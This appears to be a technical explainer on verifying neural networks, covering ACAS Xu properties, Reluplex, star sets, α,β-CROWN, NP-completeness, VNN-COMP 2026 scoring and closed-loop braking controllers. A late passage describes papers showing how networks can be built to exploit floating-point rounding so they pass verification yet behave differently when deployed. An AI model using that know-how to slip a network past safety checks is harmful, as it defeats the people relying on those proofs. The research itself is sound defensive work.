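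Property 8 requires the lowest score to belong to "clear of conflict" or "weak left", two of the five advisories. It applies to the network for a previous advisory of "weak left" and 100 seconds until the loss of vertical separation. The intruder may be up to 60,760 feet away, in a direction between −π and −0.75π, which is within 45 degrees to the right of straight behind the drone. The two headings differ by at most 0.1 radians, and both speeds are between 600 and 1,200 feet per second.

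At the speeds in property 3, the aircraft close the gap between them in less than a second. A proof of this property shows that the network never reports a clear path in that position. The proof covers only single outputs, but whether the aircraft avoid each other depends on the advice over the whole flight.

### Results of 2017

Reluplex checked some properties on many networks and others on only one, for a total of 171 queries. It proved that the property held in 130, found violations in 36 and ran out of time on 5.

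| Property | Situation and requirement | Proved | Violated | Timed out | Hours for solved queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | distant, slow intruder: score for "clear" at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 109.6 |
| 2 | same situation: "clear" is not the worst advisory | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23.0 |
| 3 | intruder ahead and oncoming: not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 7.8 |
| 4 | slower intruder ahead, flying the same way: not "clear" | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
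| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.4 |
| 6 | intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50.1 |
| 7 | large vertical separation: no strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 8 | intruder behind, after "weak left": "clear" or "weak left" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11.1 |
| 9 | intruder nearby, after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 27.7 |
| 10 | intruder far away: "clear" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

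The violation of property 8 is a genuine fault. The property covers encounters in which the drone has just been advised "weak left", an intruder is behind it and to the right, flying in nearly the same direction, and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 100 seconds. Only "clear of conflict" and "weak left" are allowed, but in at least one such encounter the network recommends a right turn or a strong left turn. This advice also differs from the lookup table the network was supposed to reproduce. Simulations had already revealed the discrepancy, and the verifier confirmed it with a concrete input.

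Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the engineers judged the behaviour acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that advisory was a turn, "clear of conflict" can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away. The 35 counterexamples are reachability examples under the written specification, which was stricter than the engineers needed.

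### Turning a requirement into a search

Each query is a search for an input that breaks the requirement. For property 1, this input is a set of five measurements within the stated ranges for which the "clear" score exceeds 1,500. For property 3, a violation requires the "clear" score to be no higher than each of the other four scores, so the query has four inequalities on the outputs.

Property 8 is violated if another advisory scores lower than both "clear" and "weak left". That advisory could be "weak right", "strong right" or "strong left", and each gives its own pair of inequalities, so checking the property takes three searches. The property holds only if none of them finds a violation.

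All these conditions are linear. Apart from the ReLUs, the network is linear too, since each layer only forms weighted sums and adds constants. The ReLUs make the search difficult, and the methods below differ mainly in how they handle them.

### Reluplex

The simplex method is a standard way to find numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities. It starts with trial values for the variables. If one is outside its limits, the method corrects it by adjusting another variable that can change within its own limits, while keeping the equations true. If no such adjustment is possible, the system has no solution.

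Reluplex extends this method to ReLUs. It gives each ReLU two variables, for its incoming and outgoing values, and at first doesn't require the outgoing value to be the ReLU of the incoming one. Once all variables are within their limits, it looks for a ReLU whose outgoing value is wrong for its incoming value and changes one of the two. This may push other variables outside their limits, so the program goes back to correcting those.

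Katz and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on a small network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). They look for an input between 0 and 1 with an output between 0.5 and 1.

1. All variables start at 0. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the equations true, it also raises the first ReLU's outgoing value to 0.5.
2. That ReLU's incoming value is still 0, so the pair is wrong. Reluplex raises the incoming value to 0.5.
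3. This forces the network's input x to be 0.5 as well, and the second ReLU's incoming value to be −0.5. Its outgoing value is 0, which is correct.

Every condition now holds, and the search returns x = 0.5. The search did not need to fix any ReLU as on or off in advance.

Sometimes these repairs repeat without reaching a solution. This would happen with the two-input network from the first section, y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), if we required y to be at most 1.5. Interval arithmetic gives a range from 0 to 2, which is too wide to show whether the requirement holds. Reluplex would search for an input with y ≥ 1.5, but none exists, so each repair breaks something else.

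After five repairs of the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases. With the first ReLU on, x1 is at least x2, and with it off, x1 is at most x2. In both cases y is at most 1, as the first section showed, so the requirement holds. Splitting on one ReLU also determined whether the other was on or off. Similarly, in the aircraft networks, after splits on about 10 per cent of the ReLUs, the limits on the variables often determined the states of all the rest.

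With 300 ReLUs, there could be up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, but the search for the violation of property 8 needed 116,697 splits, nested at most 69 deep. Katz and colleagues also gave eight simpler queries to five general-purpose solvers, allowing four hours per query. Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, solved three, two logic solvers solved two each, and the other two solved none. Reluplex solved all eight, each in less than two minutes.

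The size of the input region also affects how long a proof takes. Katz and colleagues tested whether one network's advice stays the same when every input changes by at most δ. For one starting point, the proof took 6 seconds with δ = 0.01 and about four hours with δ = 0.1. For another point, Reluplex found an input within δ = 0.05 that led to different advice.

The 130 proofs could be wrong because of rounding errors. Reluplex is sound in exact arithmetic, but the program used floating-point arithmetic for speed. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues say this increases confidence but doesn't guarantee soundness. The violations are easier to trust because anyone can check them by running the network on the reported input.

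Proofs could be made just as easy to check. In the case where x1 is at least x2, the conditions y ≥ 1.5, y = x1 − x2, x1 ≤ 1 and x2 ≥ 0 add up to 0 ≤ −0.5, which is false. In general, a set of linear conditions has no solution exactly when some weighted sum of them gives a contradiction like this. Gokavarapu proposes that verifiers save the weights for every case, so that a separate program can check the sums in exact arithmetic. If the cases together cover the whole region and each one gives a contradiction, the requirement is proved.

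### Star sets

Instead of searching for one bad input, a verifier can push the whole input region through the network, layer by layer. It needs a way to describe regions that keeps track of how the values depend on each other. Tumlin and colleagues use star sets for this in their program NNV. A star set contains all points of the form

c + a₁v₁ + … + aₘvₘ,

where c is a fixed point, the v's are fixed directions, and the coefficients a₁ to aₘ must satisfy a list of linear inequalities.

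For the two-input network, the unit square is the star set with c = (0, 0), directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both coefficients between 0 and 1. The first layer computes x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. To apply it, the program changes only the directions, to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and keeps the same inequalities. The new set is the line segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). Interval arithmetic would instead keep the square around that segment, including the point (1, 1), which the layer cannot output.

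A ReLU can bend the set, so an exact analysis cuts it in two. The half with a₁ ≥ a₂ becomes the points (a₁ − a₂, 0), and the other half becomes (0, a₂ − a₁). Adding the two coordinates gives an output between 0 and 1 in both halves. This range is the exact reachable set, and it proves that the output stays within the limit of 1.5.

The coefficients still record which inputs each output came from. If the limit were 0.8, the program could add the condition a₁ − a₂ > 0.8 to the first half to get one of the two triangles of violating inputs, then do the same with the other half to get the second. Kaulen and colleagues describe how NNV can construct the complete set of counterexamples this way. The complete set is more useful to an engineer than a single counterexample because it shows how large the faulty region is.

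However, each ReLU can double the number of star sets. Only unstable ReLUs, which are on for some inputs in the region and off for others, require a cut. If too many ReLUs are unstable, NNV can keep one larger set and describe each unstable ReLU by linear inequalities that its true output always satisfies. A failed proof is then inconclusive, as with interval arithmetic. In the competition, NNV first searched sample inputs for a counterexample, then used these larger sets, and used the exact analysis only when the larger sets were too loose.

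### Linear bounds with branch and bound

Calculating with star sets often means solving many linear programs, that is, finding the highest or lowest value of a linear expression under linear conditions. The verifier α,β-CROWN uses an approach that takes less computation, bounding the output directly by linear functions of the inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how α,β-CROWN combines these bounds with splitting and processes many pieces at once on a graphics processor.

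The first section gave a straight line that lies above a ReLU. For the two-input network, this line is enough to prove that y is at most 1 without any splitting. The lower bound is also a straight line, αz, and the verifier can use any slope α between 0 and 1 because ReLU(z) is at least αz for all of them.

A poor choice of slopes gives a poor bound. Writing s for x1 − x2, the two ReLUs are at least α₁s and −α₂s, so

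y ≥ (α₁ − α₂)s.

With slopes of 1 and 0, this gives only y ≥ −1, but with two equal slopes it gives the exact bound, y ≥ 0. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to these slopes, which the program improves iteratively using gradients. If it stops early, the bound is looser than necessary but still valid, because every slope between 0 and 1 is allowed.

When the bounds are too loose, the verifier divides the problem and bounds each part separately. It discards the parts whose bounds already satisfy the requirement and divides the others again. This method, called branch and bound, can divide the input ranges or split on an unstable ReLU.

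Even interval arithmetic can prove the requirement for the two-input network once the range of x1 is cut in half. If x1 is between 0 and 0.5, then x1 − x2 is at most 0.5 and x2 − x1 is at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. If x1 is between 0.5 and 1, the two limits swap, and y is again at most 1.5. Dividing the inputs suits ACAS Xu because it has only five of them, so halving every range produces 32 boxes, whereas doing the same for a picture with 784 pixels would produce 2⁷⁸⁴.

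Splitting on a ReLU adds a condition such as s ≥ 0, and the "β" refers to a way of using that condition. Suppose the program needs a lower bound on s in this case. The lowest value of s over the whole square is −1. But wherever s ≥ 0, subtracting βs with a positive β can't make an expression larger, so the minimum of s − βs over the square is also a valid lower bound. With β = 1, this expression is 0 everywhere, which raises the bound from −1 to 0. The program also adjusts β by gradients, and doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case.

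### Why the problem is NP-complete

None of these methods is fast on every network. Katz and colleagues argued in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete. The result is correct, but both parts of their proof had errors, which Sälzer and Lange corrected in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022).

A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here "yes" means that a counterexample exists, and the obvious evidence is the counterexample itself. But a counterexample is a list of real numbers, and the original proof did not show that one can always be written with a short list of digits.

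Sälzer and Lange use different evidence, a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once this list is fixed, the network is linear, and a computer can solve the remaining linear program in polynomial time. Linear programs with fractions as coefficients also have solutions of limited length, so a short counterexample exists after all. The whole problem therefore takes only polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, because that also limits the number of on-off combinations.

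The other part of the proof shows that verification is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula has variables that can be true or false, and clauses such as "A or B or not C". The question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. To turn a formula into a network, represent true by 1 and false by 0, and "not C" by 1 − C. A clause with the values p, q and r then becomes

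1 − ReLU(1 − p − q − r),

which is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. If the outputs for all m clauses add up to m, the formula is satisfied.

The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. The 2017 proof tried to exclude them by requiring

ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε)

to lie between 0 and a small number ε. With ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, however, both terms are zero, so the check lets 0.5 through. This breaks the whole construction. If every variable is 0.5, then so is its negation, each clause adds up to 1.5, and all clauses count as true. The network would reach the required output even for a formula that nobody can satisfy.

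The corrected check is |x − ½| − ½ = 0, which is true only for 0 and 1. Two ReLUs can compute the absolute value, just as in the two-input network. Sälzer and Lange also fit the whole formula into a network with one hidden layer and one output:

y = Σ |xᵢ − ½| − Σ ReLU(1 − pⱼ − qⱼ − rⱼ).

The left-hand sum runs over the n variables and the right-hand sum over the m clauses. With inputs between 0 and 1, y reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1 and no clause is false. For the single clause "A or B or not C", the input (0, 0, 1) gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is too low. The input (1, 0, 1) satisfies the clause and gives 1.5, which is n/2. Networks are hard to verify in general even if their weights and constants can only be zero, one positive value or one negative value.

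NP-completeness means that a polynomial-time method for all networks would also solve 3-SAT and every other problem in NP in polynomial time. Most computer scientists doubt that this is possible, but nobody has proved it impossible. The result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a particular trained network is hard to verify. Reluplex needed far fewer splits on ACAS Xu than the worst case allows.

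It also doesn't show that verification takes exponential time. Such claims used to rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, according to which 3-SAT needs exponential time in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted this hypothesis in October 2026. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) give the running time of the new algorithms as

2 to the power O(n log log n / √(log n)).

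The exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, which is enough to refute the hypothesis.

Brunner and colleagues recommend a weaker conjecture from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. It implies that 3-SAT can't be solved in time 2 to the power n^(1−ε) for any fixed ε above zero, and the new algorithms don't contradict it. Sälzer and Lange's network has only 2n + m ReLUs, so Brunner and colleagues' theorem extends this limit to verification, with the number of ReLUs in place of n. The limit is slightly weaker than an exponential one and holds only if the conjecture is true.

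The new 3-SAT algorithms won't speed up verifiers either. According to *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026), algorithms of this type bring no gain for general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, and no computer could store a formula of that size.

### From ten days to six hours

The 166 queries that Reluplex solved in 2017 took about 244 hours in total. The 2026 competition used a benchmark of 186 queries, described by Ladner and colleagues, and allowed 116 seconds for each query, or six hours in total. The benchmark tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six properties on one network each. Reluplex had spent 50 hours on property 6, so a program must be over 1,500 times faster to prove it within the limit. Some of that speed can come from newer hardware, since most teams used machines with a graphics processor.

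All 13 programs in the 2026 competition entered the ACAS Xu benchmark. α,β-CROWN won overall, as it had in 2025. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main part of the competition, producing 1,982 proofs and finding 1,182 violations. Only 186 of these queries come from the ACAS Xu benchmark, so the totals mostly reflect its performance on other networks.

A separate part of the competition had six benchmarks, including two newer ones based on ACAS Xu with 50 queries each. The best program on each benchmark gets 100 points. α,β-CROWN received the maximum of 600, so no other program scored higher on either ACAS Xu benchmark.

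Vibecheck came second overall in 2026. Developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool. It combines star sets, linear bounds, and branch and bound. The star-set program nnenum came eleventh without using a graphics processor, though it entered only about half of the benchmarks.

Another benchmark uses a program called ReluSplitter to make older problems harder. The program rewrites networks from ACAS Xu and other sources so that more of their ReLUs are unstable. Each new network gives the same output as the old one for every input, so the correct verdict is the same, but verifiers have more cases to check. The difficulty of a query therefore depends on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes.

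### What a repair can guarantee

Katz and colleagues planned to correct the violation of property 8 by retraining the network. Retraining on the bad encounter may fix the advice for that input, but property 8 covers a region of inputs, and other violations may remain or appear. Only a new verification run can prove that the retrained network satisfies the property.

Retraining also changes the parameters, so earlier proofs no longer apply. Reluplex had proved properties 3 and 4 for the same network, and both would need new proofs. Without them, an engineer could fix the network's advice about aircraft behind the drone and not notice a new fault in its advice about aircraft ahead.

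Some repairs are correct by construction. Suppose the two-input network's output y must not exceed 0.8. Its highest value was 1, so multiplying y by 0.8 enforces the limit, but this also changes a correct output of 0.5 to 0.4. A more careful repair subtracts ReLU(y − 0.8) from y, which lowers every value above 0.8 to exactly 0.8 and leaves all others unchanged. In exact arithmetic, this guarantees the limit without further search.

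A similar repair is possible for property 8. A few lines of ordinary code could check whether the encounter lies in the property's region and, if so, choose whichever of "clear of conflict" and "weak left" has the lower score. The combined system would satisfy property 8 for every input without changing the network's parameters. Its advice outside the region would stay the same, so proofs about encounters there would still hold.

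Even so, the chosen advisory could be the wrong one of the two, since property 8 allows both and the lookup table may give the other. The advice could also change abruptly at the edge of the region, where a small change in the intruder's direction switches the extra code on or off. To rule out either problem, engineers would have to write another specification and verify the repaired system against it.

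## VNN-COMP 2026: deciding whether a reported violation is real

Verifiers in the annual competition VNN-COMP sometimes give opposite answers to the same query, and for most queries nobody knows the right answer in advance. The organisers therefore need rules for deciding which answers to accept. Ladner and colleagues, who ran the 2026 competition, tightened these rules because the old ones allowed two contradictory answers to count as correct.

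### Points and the burden of proof

For each query, a program earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. It scores zero if it returns "unknown", crashes or runs out of time. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so guessing raises a program's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16.

The organisers then rescale the points for each benchmark so that the best program gets 100, which gives small and large benchmarks equal weight. A program with a negative total gets 0 for that benchmark.

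If programs disagree about whether a specification holds, the one that reports a violation must supply the input that causes it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the output is forbidden, each program that reported the specification as proved loses 150 points. If the input is missing or invalid, the program that reported the violation loses 150 points instead. This rule is practical because a violation is much easier to check than a proof.

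### When a tolerance creates a violation

Computers round their results, so a verifier and the organisers' software can compute slightly different outputs for the same input. Earlier competitions allowed for this by accepting counterexamples that missed the conditions by a small amount. But this tolerance also applied to the inputs, so a true specification could be judged false.

The network f(x) = x, with inputs from 0 to 1, can't violate a specification that forbids outputs above 1, because its output equals its input. But with a tolerance of 0.0001 on inputs, a program could submit x = 1.00005. The output would also be 1.00005, and the organisers would have to accept the violation. Another program could prove that the specification holds, and both answers would count as correct.

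In 2026, the organisers required every input to satisfy the specification exactly, so they would reject x = 1.00005. They also recomputed each output with fixed versions of the same software on an ordinary processor, and ignored the output the program had submitted. A counterexample could refute another program's proof only if the recomputed output broke the specification with no tolerance applied.

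If the output missed the forbidden set by no more than 0.0001, the program still got its 10 points, but the result didn't count against other programs. In the example, x = 0.99995 is a permitted input whose output is only 0.00005 below the limit. A program that submits it earns 10 points even though the specification is true. A program that proves the specification also earns 10 points, and can no longer be penalised because of a borderline input.

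Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. Their reference software rounds too, so an input very close to the limit could count as a violation on one computer and not on another. Specifying which software to use makes the decision repeatable, but doesn't determine what the network would output in exact arithmetic.

### Ranking and wrong answers

The main part of the competition had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400.

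| Place | Program | Score | Proofs | Violations | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 878 | 898 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 1,026 | 1,022 | 0 |
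| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 632 | 1,045 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 799 | 759 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 683 | 695 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 204 | 355 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 0 | 955 |

The scores partly reflect how many benchmarks each program entered. Many of the queries were also fairly easy. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic program that searches for a counterexample and then tries to bound the output without splitting the problem, solved 46 per cent of them.

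The last column combines two kinds of error: false proofs and reports of a violation without a valid input. Agate's 955 errors seem to be mostly of the second kind. Its developer blames a late bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for submission. All 46 of Agate's errors on ACAS Xu were on queries for which other programs submitted valid counterexamples, so the violations Agate reported there were probably real, even though it didn't submit valid inputs to show them.

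ACT made the opposite mistake on three ACAS Xu queries, where it reported violations of properties that several other programs had proved.

The penalty also changed the ranking. NeuralSAT came second in 2025, according to Kaulen and colleagues, and fourth in 2026. It made 86 of its 94 errors on a benchmark of 1,080 queries about networks that classify sentences. It answered 963 of these queries correctly, but it lost more points for the errors than it gained for the correct answers, so its score for the benchmark was 0. If it had returned "unknown" for those 86 queries, it would have scored 89.2 on the benchmark and finished third overall, about one point ahead of PyRAT.

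### Proofs that nobody refuted

The competition treats a claimed proof as correct unless some program finds a valid counterexample, so a program can earn points for claiming a proof it doesn't have.

SobolBox, for example, samples the network's outputs, searches for the highest and lowest values, and reports that the specification holds if the range it finds contains no violation. The true range may be wider, so SobolBox's developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox still earned full points for 115 such verdicts on ACAS Xu, which were very likely correct because other programs reached the same answers by sound methods. On a benchmark of image-generating networks, it wrongly reported that the specification held for two queries where other programs found violations.

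The results for vision transformers, a type of image classifier, are harder to judge. ACT reported proving all 200 specifications in this benchmark, in about one second each. α,β-CROWN proved 123 within the limit of 100 seconds each, and Vibecheck proved 111. On a benchmark of more conventional image classifiers, ACT proved only 35 specifications, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. ACT may still have an unusually good method for vision transformers.

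The competition provides little evidence either way. Before the contest, the benchmark's designers removed every query for which a gradient search with 1,000 starting points found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "proved" would be hard to refute. The designers warn that the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. The other verifiers' scores were scaled against ACT's 200 verdicts, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark to 61.5.

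### Queries with known answers

One way to test proofs is to build queries whose answers the designer already knows. The SAT ReLU benchmark does this with 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of which have a solution. It turns each formula into a network much as the NP-completeness proof does, so a counterexample exists exactly when the formula has a solution. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT and Bright answered all 100 queries correctly. SuperSimple made 14 errors, all on solvable formulas.

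SoundnessBench instead hides counterexamples in networks where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. A network with one input x, between 0 and 1, can illustrate the idea:

y = ReLU(1 − 1000 |x − 0.3|).

The output is 0 almost everywhere but rises to a narrow peak of 1 at x = 0.3. Suppose the specification forbids outputs above 0.5. A gradient search that starts away from the peak finds a slope of zero, so it stays where it started. The designer knows that x = 0.3 is a counterexample, so any program that reports a proof must be wrong.

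The 2026 version of SoundnessBench had 60 queries. Five programs each had 14 proofs, but they differed widely in how many violations they found.

| Program | Proofs | Violations | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |

CORA found none of the violations, but it didn't claim that any of these specifications were true, so it passed the soundness test. NeuralSAT gave wrong answers to eight queries for which α,β-CROWN had a valid counterexample. For two of those queries, no other program found a counterexample. If NeuralSAT's answers to those two were false proofs, they would have earned points without α,β-CROWN in the competition.

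α,β-CROWN's own error was on a query that no other program answered. Since nobody had a counterexample that could refute a proof, α,β-CROWN must have reported a violation with an invalid input. Its developers also designed this benchmark and knew how it hides violations, so its 45 counterexamples are weaker evidence of how well it would search an unfamiliar network.

Ladner and colleagues are considering using known answers to score such benchmarks in future, so that a tool would lose points for a false proof even if no competitor could refute it.

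### Proofs about networks that round

A correct proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not hold for the deployed network, which rounds. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that this difference can invalidate a verifier's guarantee. Someone who can also change the network's structure or parameters can cause errors even in CROWN, the fast bounding method on which α,β-CROWN builds. Jia and Rinard concluded that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against a malicious input or a malicious network.

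A verifier can account for its own rounding errors. In interval arithmetic, for instance, it can round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the interval always contains the exact result. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that accounting for these errors isn't enough, because the deployed network may add the same numbers in a different order.

The standard 64-bit floating-point format can represent 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2 but not 2⁵³ + 1. The exact sum of 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ is 1. If a computer adds 2⁵³ and −2⁵³ first, it gets 0, then adds 1 and returns 1. If it adds 2⁵³ and 1 first, it rounds the result down to 2⁵³ and returns 0. A verifier that uses the first order finds an interval containing only 1. This interval is sound for the exact sum, but a computer that uses the second order outputs 0, which lies outside it.

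The result also depends on the number format. Adding 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴ in that order gives 1 in the 64-bit format but 0 in the 32-bit one. A verifier that works at higher precision than the deployed network can therefore compute a more accurate result that differs from the network's actual output.

On parallel hardware, the order of additions can vary from run to run, so the same input can produce different outputs. *No Soundness in the Real World* defines a stricter specification for deployed networks, which requires every output that can occur on the given hardware and software to be in the safe set. The paper's authors know of no verifier that guarantees this when the order can vary.

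In an ordinary network, rounding differences are usually small and matter mainly when an output is close to its limit. If an engineer knows that the total rounding error is at most 0.001, proving that the exact output stays below 0.999 guarantees that the deployed output stays below 1. But *No Soundness in the Real World* shows that the difference between the exact network and the deployed one can be arbitrarily large if someone designs the network that way. The paper presents networks that behave normally in exact arithmetic but change their answers, without needing a special input, when the computer uses a particular precision or order of operations. All the verifiers tested in the paper failed to detect this change.

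This result is stronger than Jia and Rinard's attack on the arithmetic, which, according to the later paper, works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision. The networks in the later paper can exploit the order of operations even when the precision is the same.

Some verifiers address part of the problem. PyRAT's developers say it accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. In 2026 they chose a machine with a GPU, so this may not hold for all of PyRAT's 1,586 proofs. Even where it holds, the proof covers the network computed in exact arithmetic, not every order of operations a computer might use.

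Both papers suggest avoiding this problem by deploying networks that use whole numbers or a fixed number of decimal places. Rounding is then either absent or has a known limit that a verifier can include in the proof. The drawback is that engineers have to convert the network before verifying it.

### Proofs that another program can check

The most useful evidence for verdicts like ACT's 200 proofs would be a file that a second program could check. Ladner and colleagues want the competition to require such files eventually, and cite three papers from 2022 to 2026 on how to produce them. NeuralSAT's developers wrote one of these papers.

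One way to do this is Gokavarapu's proposal from the ACAS Xu section, a file that records a contradiction for every case. Every split replaces one case with two, so a proof with 100,000 splits has 100,001 cases. Checking them all can take a lot of storage and time, but the checking program can be much simpler than the verifier, so people can inspect it more thoroughly.

Checkable proofs would be particularly useful for a program like Vibecheck, whose developers had an AI system write the code. Vibecheck made no known errors in the competition, which is good evidence that it works well on these benchmarks. With a proof file, people could check a result without relying on that record or reading the code. A proof about exact numbers would still not cover rounding in the deployed network.

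### Comparing two inputs in VNN-LIB 2.0

Competitors also have to agree on what a specification means. VNN-LIB 1.0 had no precise grammar and no standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own reader, and the readers accepted slightly different files. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar and ready-made readers for several programming languages. It also allows nonlinear formulas and specifications that involve several runs of one network or several different networks.

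Under version 1.0 of the format, benchmark designers often had to put part of the specification inside the network. In one benchmark, a network steers an aircraft on the ground, and its permitted outputs depend on its inputs. Version 1.0 couldn't relate inputs to outputs directly, so the designers added connections that copy the inputs to the output layer. Another benchmark, about power grids, builds sine and cosine functions into the network for a similar reason.

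All 24 main benchmarks had a version in the new language in 2026, and four of the six additional ones used only that language, including the two based on ACAS Xu. Judging by its name, one ACAS Xu benchmark tests monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must give a larger output. Four programs found violations in all 50 of its queries.

A violation of monotonicity is a pair of inputs, neither of which is a counterexample by itself. For the two-input network from the first section, which outputs |x1 − x2|, a specification might require that raising x1 never lower the output. The pair (0, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) violates it because the output falls from 0.5 to 0.

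As the first section explained, VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express a search for invariant examples when a formula gives the correct answers. But if the query requires two output scores to be exactly equal, rounding will often leave a tiny difference between them. Under the 2026 rules, such a pair would be a borderline result, which earns points but can't refute another program's proof. It would be safer to ask for two scores that differ by at most 0.001, or for two outputs with the same label.

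VNN-LIB 2.0 could also help when no formula is available, because a specification can include a second network as the oracle. A verifier could then look for two pictures that the tested network labels alike and the second network labels differently. But if the second network changes its label when the digit hasn't changed, the verifier will report a false invariant example, and a person would have to look at the two pictures to notice the mistake.

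## Controllers that leave an invariant set: a braking car and aircraft avoidance

A neural network that steers a car or an aircraft works in a closed loop, where each output changes the vehicle's state and the new state becomes the network's next input. Proofs about single outputs, like those for ACAS Xu, don't rule out a collision, because a series of outputs can cause one even if each output meets its specification.

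Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s towards an obstacle 50 m ahead. A network sets the acceleration every half second, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 5 m/s². A written rule forbids accelerating within 30 m of an obstacle. In its first two decisions, the network accelerates the car at 2 m/s². The rule allows both, since the obstacle is 50 m away at the first decision and 39.75 m away at the second. After the second half second, the car is 29 m from the obstacle and moving at 22 m/s. The network then brakes as hard as it can, but stopping takes 48.4 m, so the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s even though every output complied with the rule.

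*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Clavière, Asselin and colleagues, 2020) argues for proving the safety of the whole system rather than of each component separately. Under aviation standards, engineers divide a system's safety requirements among its components and verify each component against its own specification. A network's expected behaviour is usually defined only by a set of examples, so there is no complete specification to verify it against. A requirement on the whole system avoids this problem because it only has to define which states count as failures, such as two aircraft being less than 500 feet apart.

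### The set of states from which the car can stop

A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. It can therefore stop within a distance d exactly when

v² ≤ 2bd.

The states that satisfy this condition form a control-invariant set, because full braking always keeps the car inside it. Each metre of full braking lowers both v² and 2bd by 2b, so their difference stays constant until the car stops.

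By contrast, the set of all states in which the car hasn't hit anything yet is not control-invariant. A car that is 1 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s hasn't hit it, but no action can prevent the crash.

A control-invariant set reduces safety for all time to a check on one step. Let K be the set, π(x) the network's action in state x, and F(x, u) the state that follows after one control step with action u. The network has to satisfy

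for all x in K, F(x, π(x)) lies in K.

If the car starts in K, it is still in K after one step, so it is still in K after two steps, and so on. Since K contains no crashes, the car never crashes.

With b = 5 m/s², d = 50 m and v = 20 m/s, the car starts inside the set, because v² = 400 is less than 2bd = 500. The next state depends on the acceleration the network outputs.

| Acceleration (m/s²) | Speed after 0.5 s (m/s) | Distance left (m) | v² | 2bd | Inside the set? |
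|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21 | 39.75 | 441 | 397.5 | no |
| 0 | 20 | 40 | 400 | 400 | yes, on the edge |
| −5 | 17.5 | 40.625 | 306.25 | 406.25 | yes |

If the car accelerates, half a second later it is still almost 40 m from the obstacle but needs 44.1 m to stop. Even with full braking from then on, it hits the obstacle 2.9 seconds later at 6.6 m/s. The one-step check detects the fault when the network outputs the acceleration, without simulating the crash. If a network accelerates from the starting state, that state is a counterexample to the specification that the next state must lie in K.

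If the car is inside the set at the end of a half-second step, it was inside for the whole step. This is because the car can't brake harder than b, so v² − 2bd never decreases while the car moves forward.

### Forward reachable sets over a fixed time

Often nobody knows a control-invariant set for a system. A verifier can instead start from a set of initial states and calculate which states the system can reach. At each control step, it bounds the network's outputs over the current set, uses those bounds and the equations of motion to calculate the next set, and checks that the next set contains no failure states.

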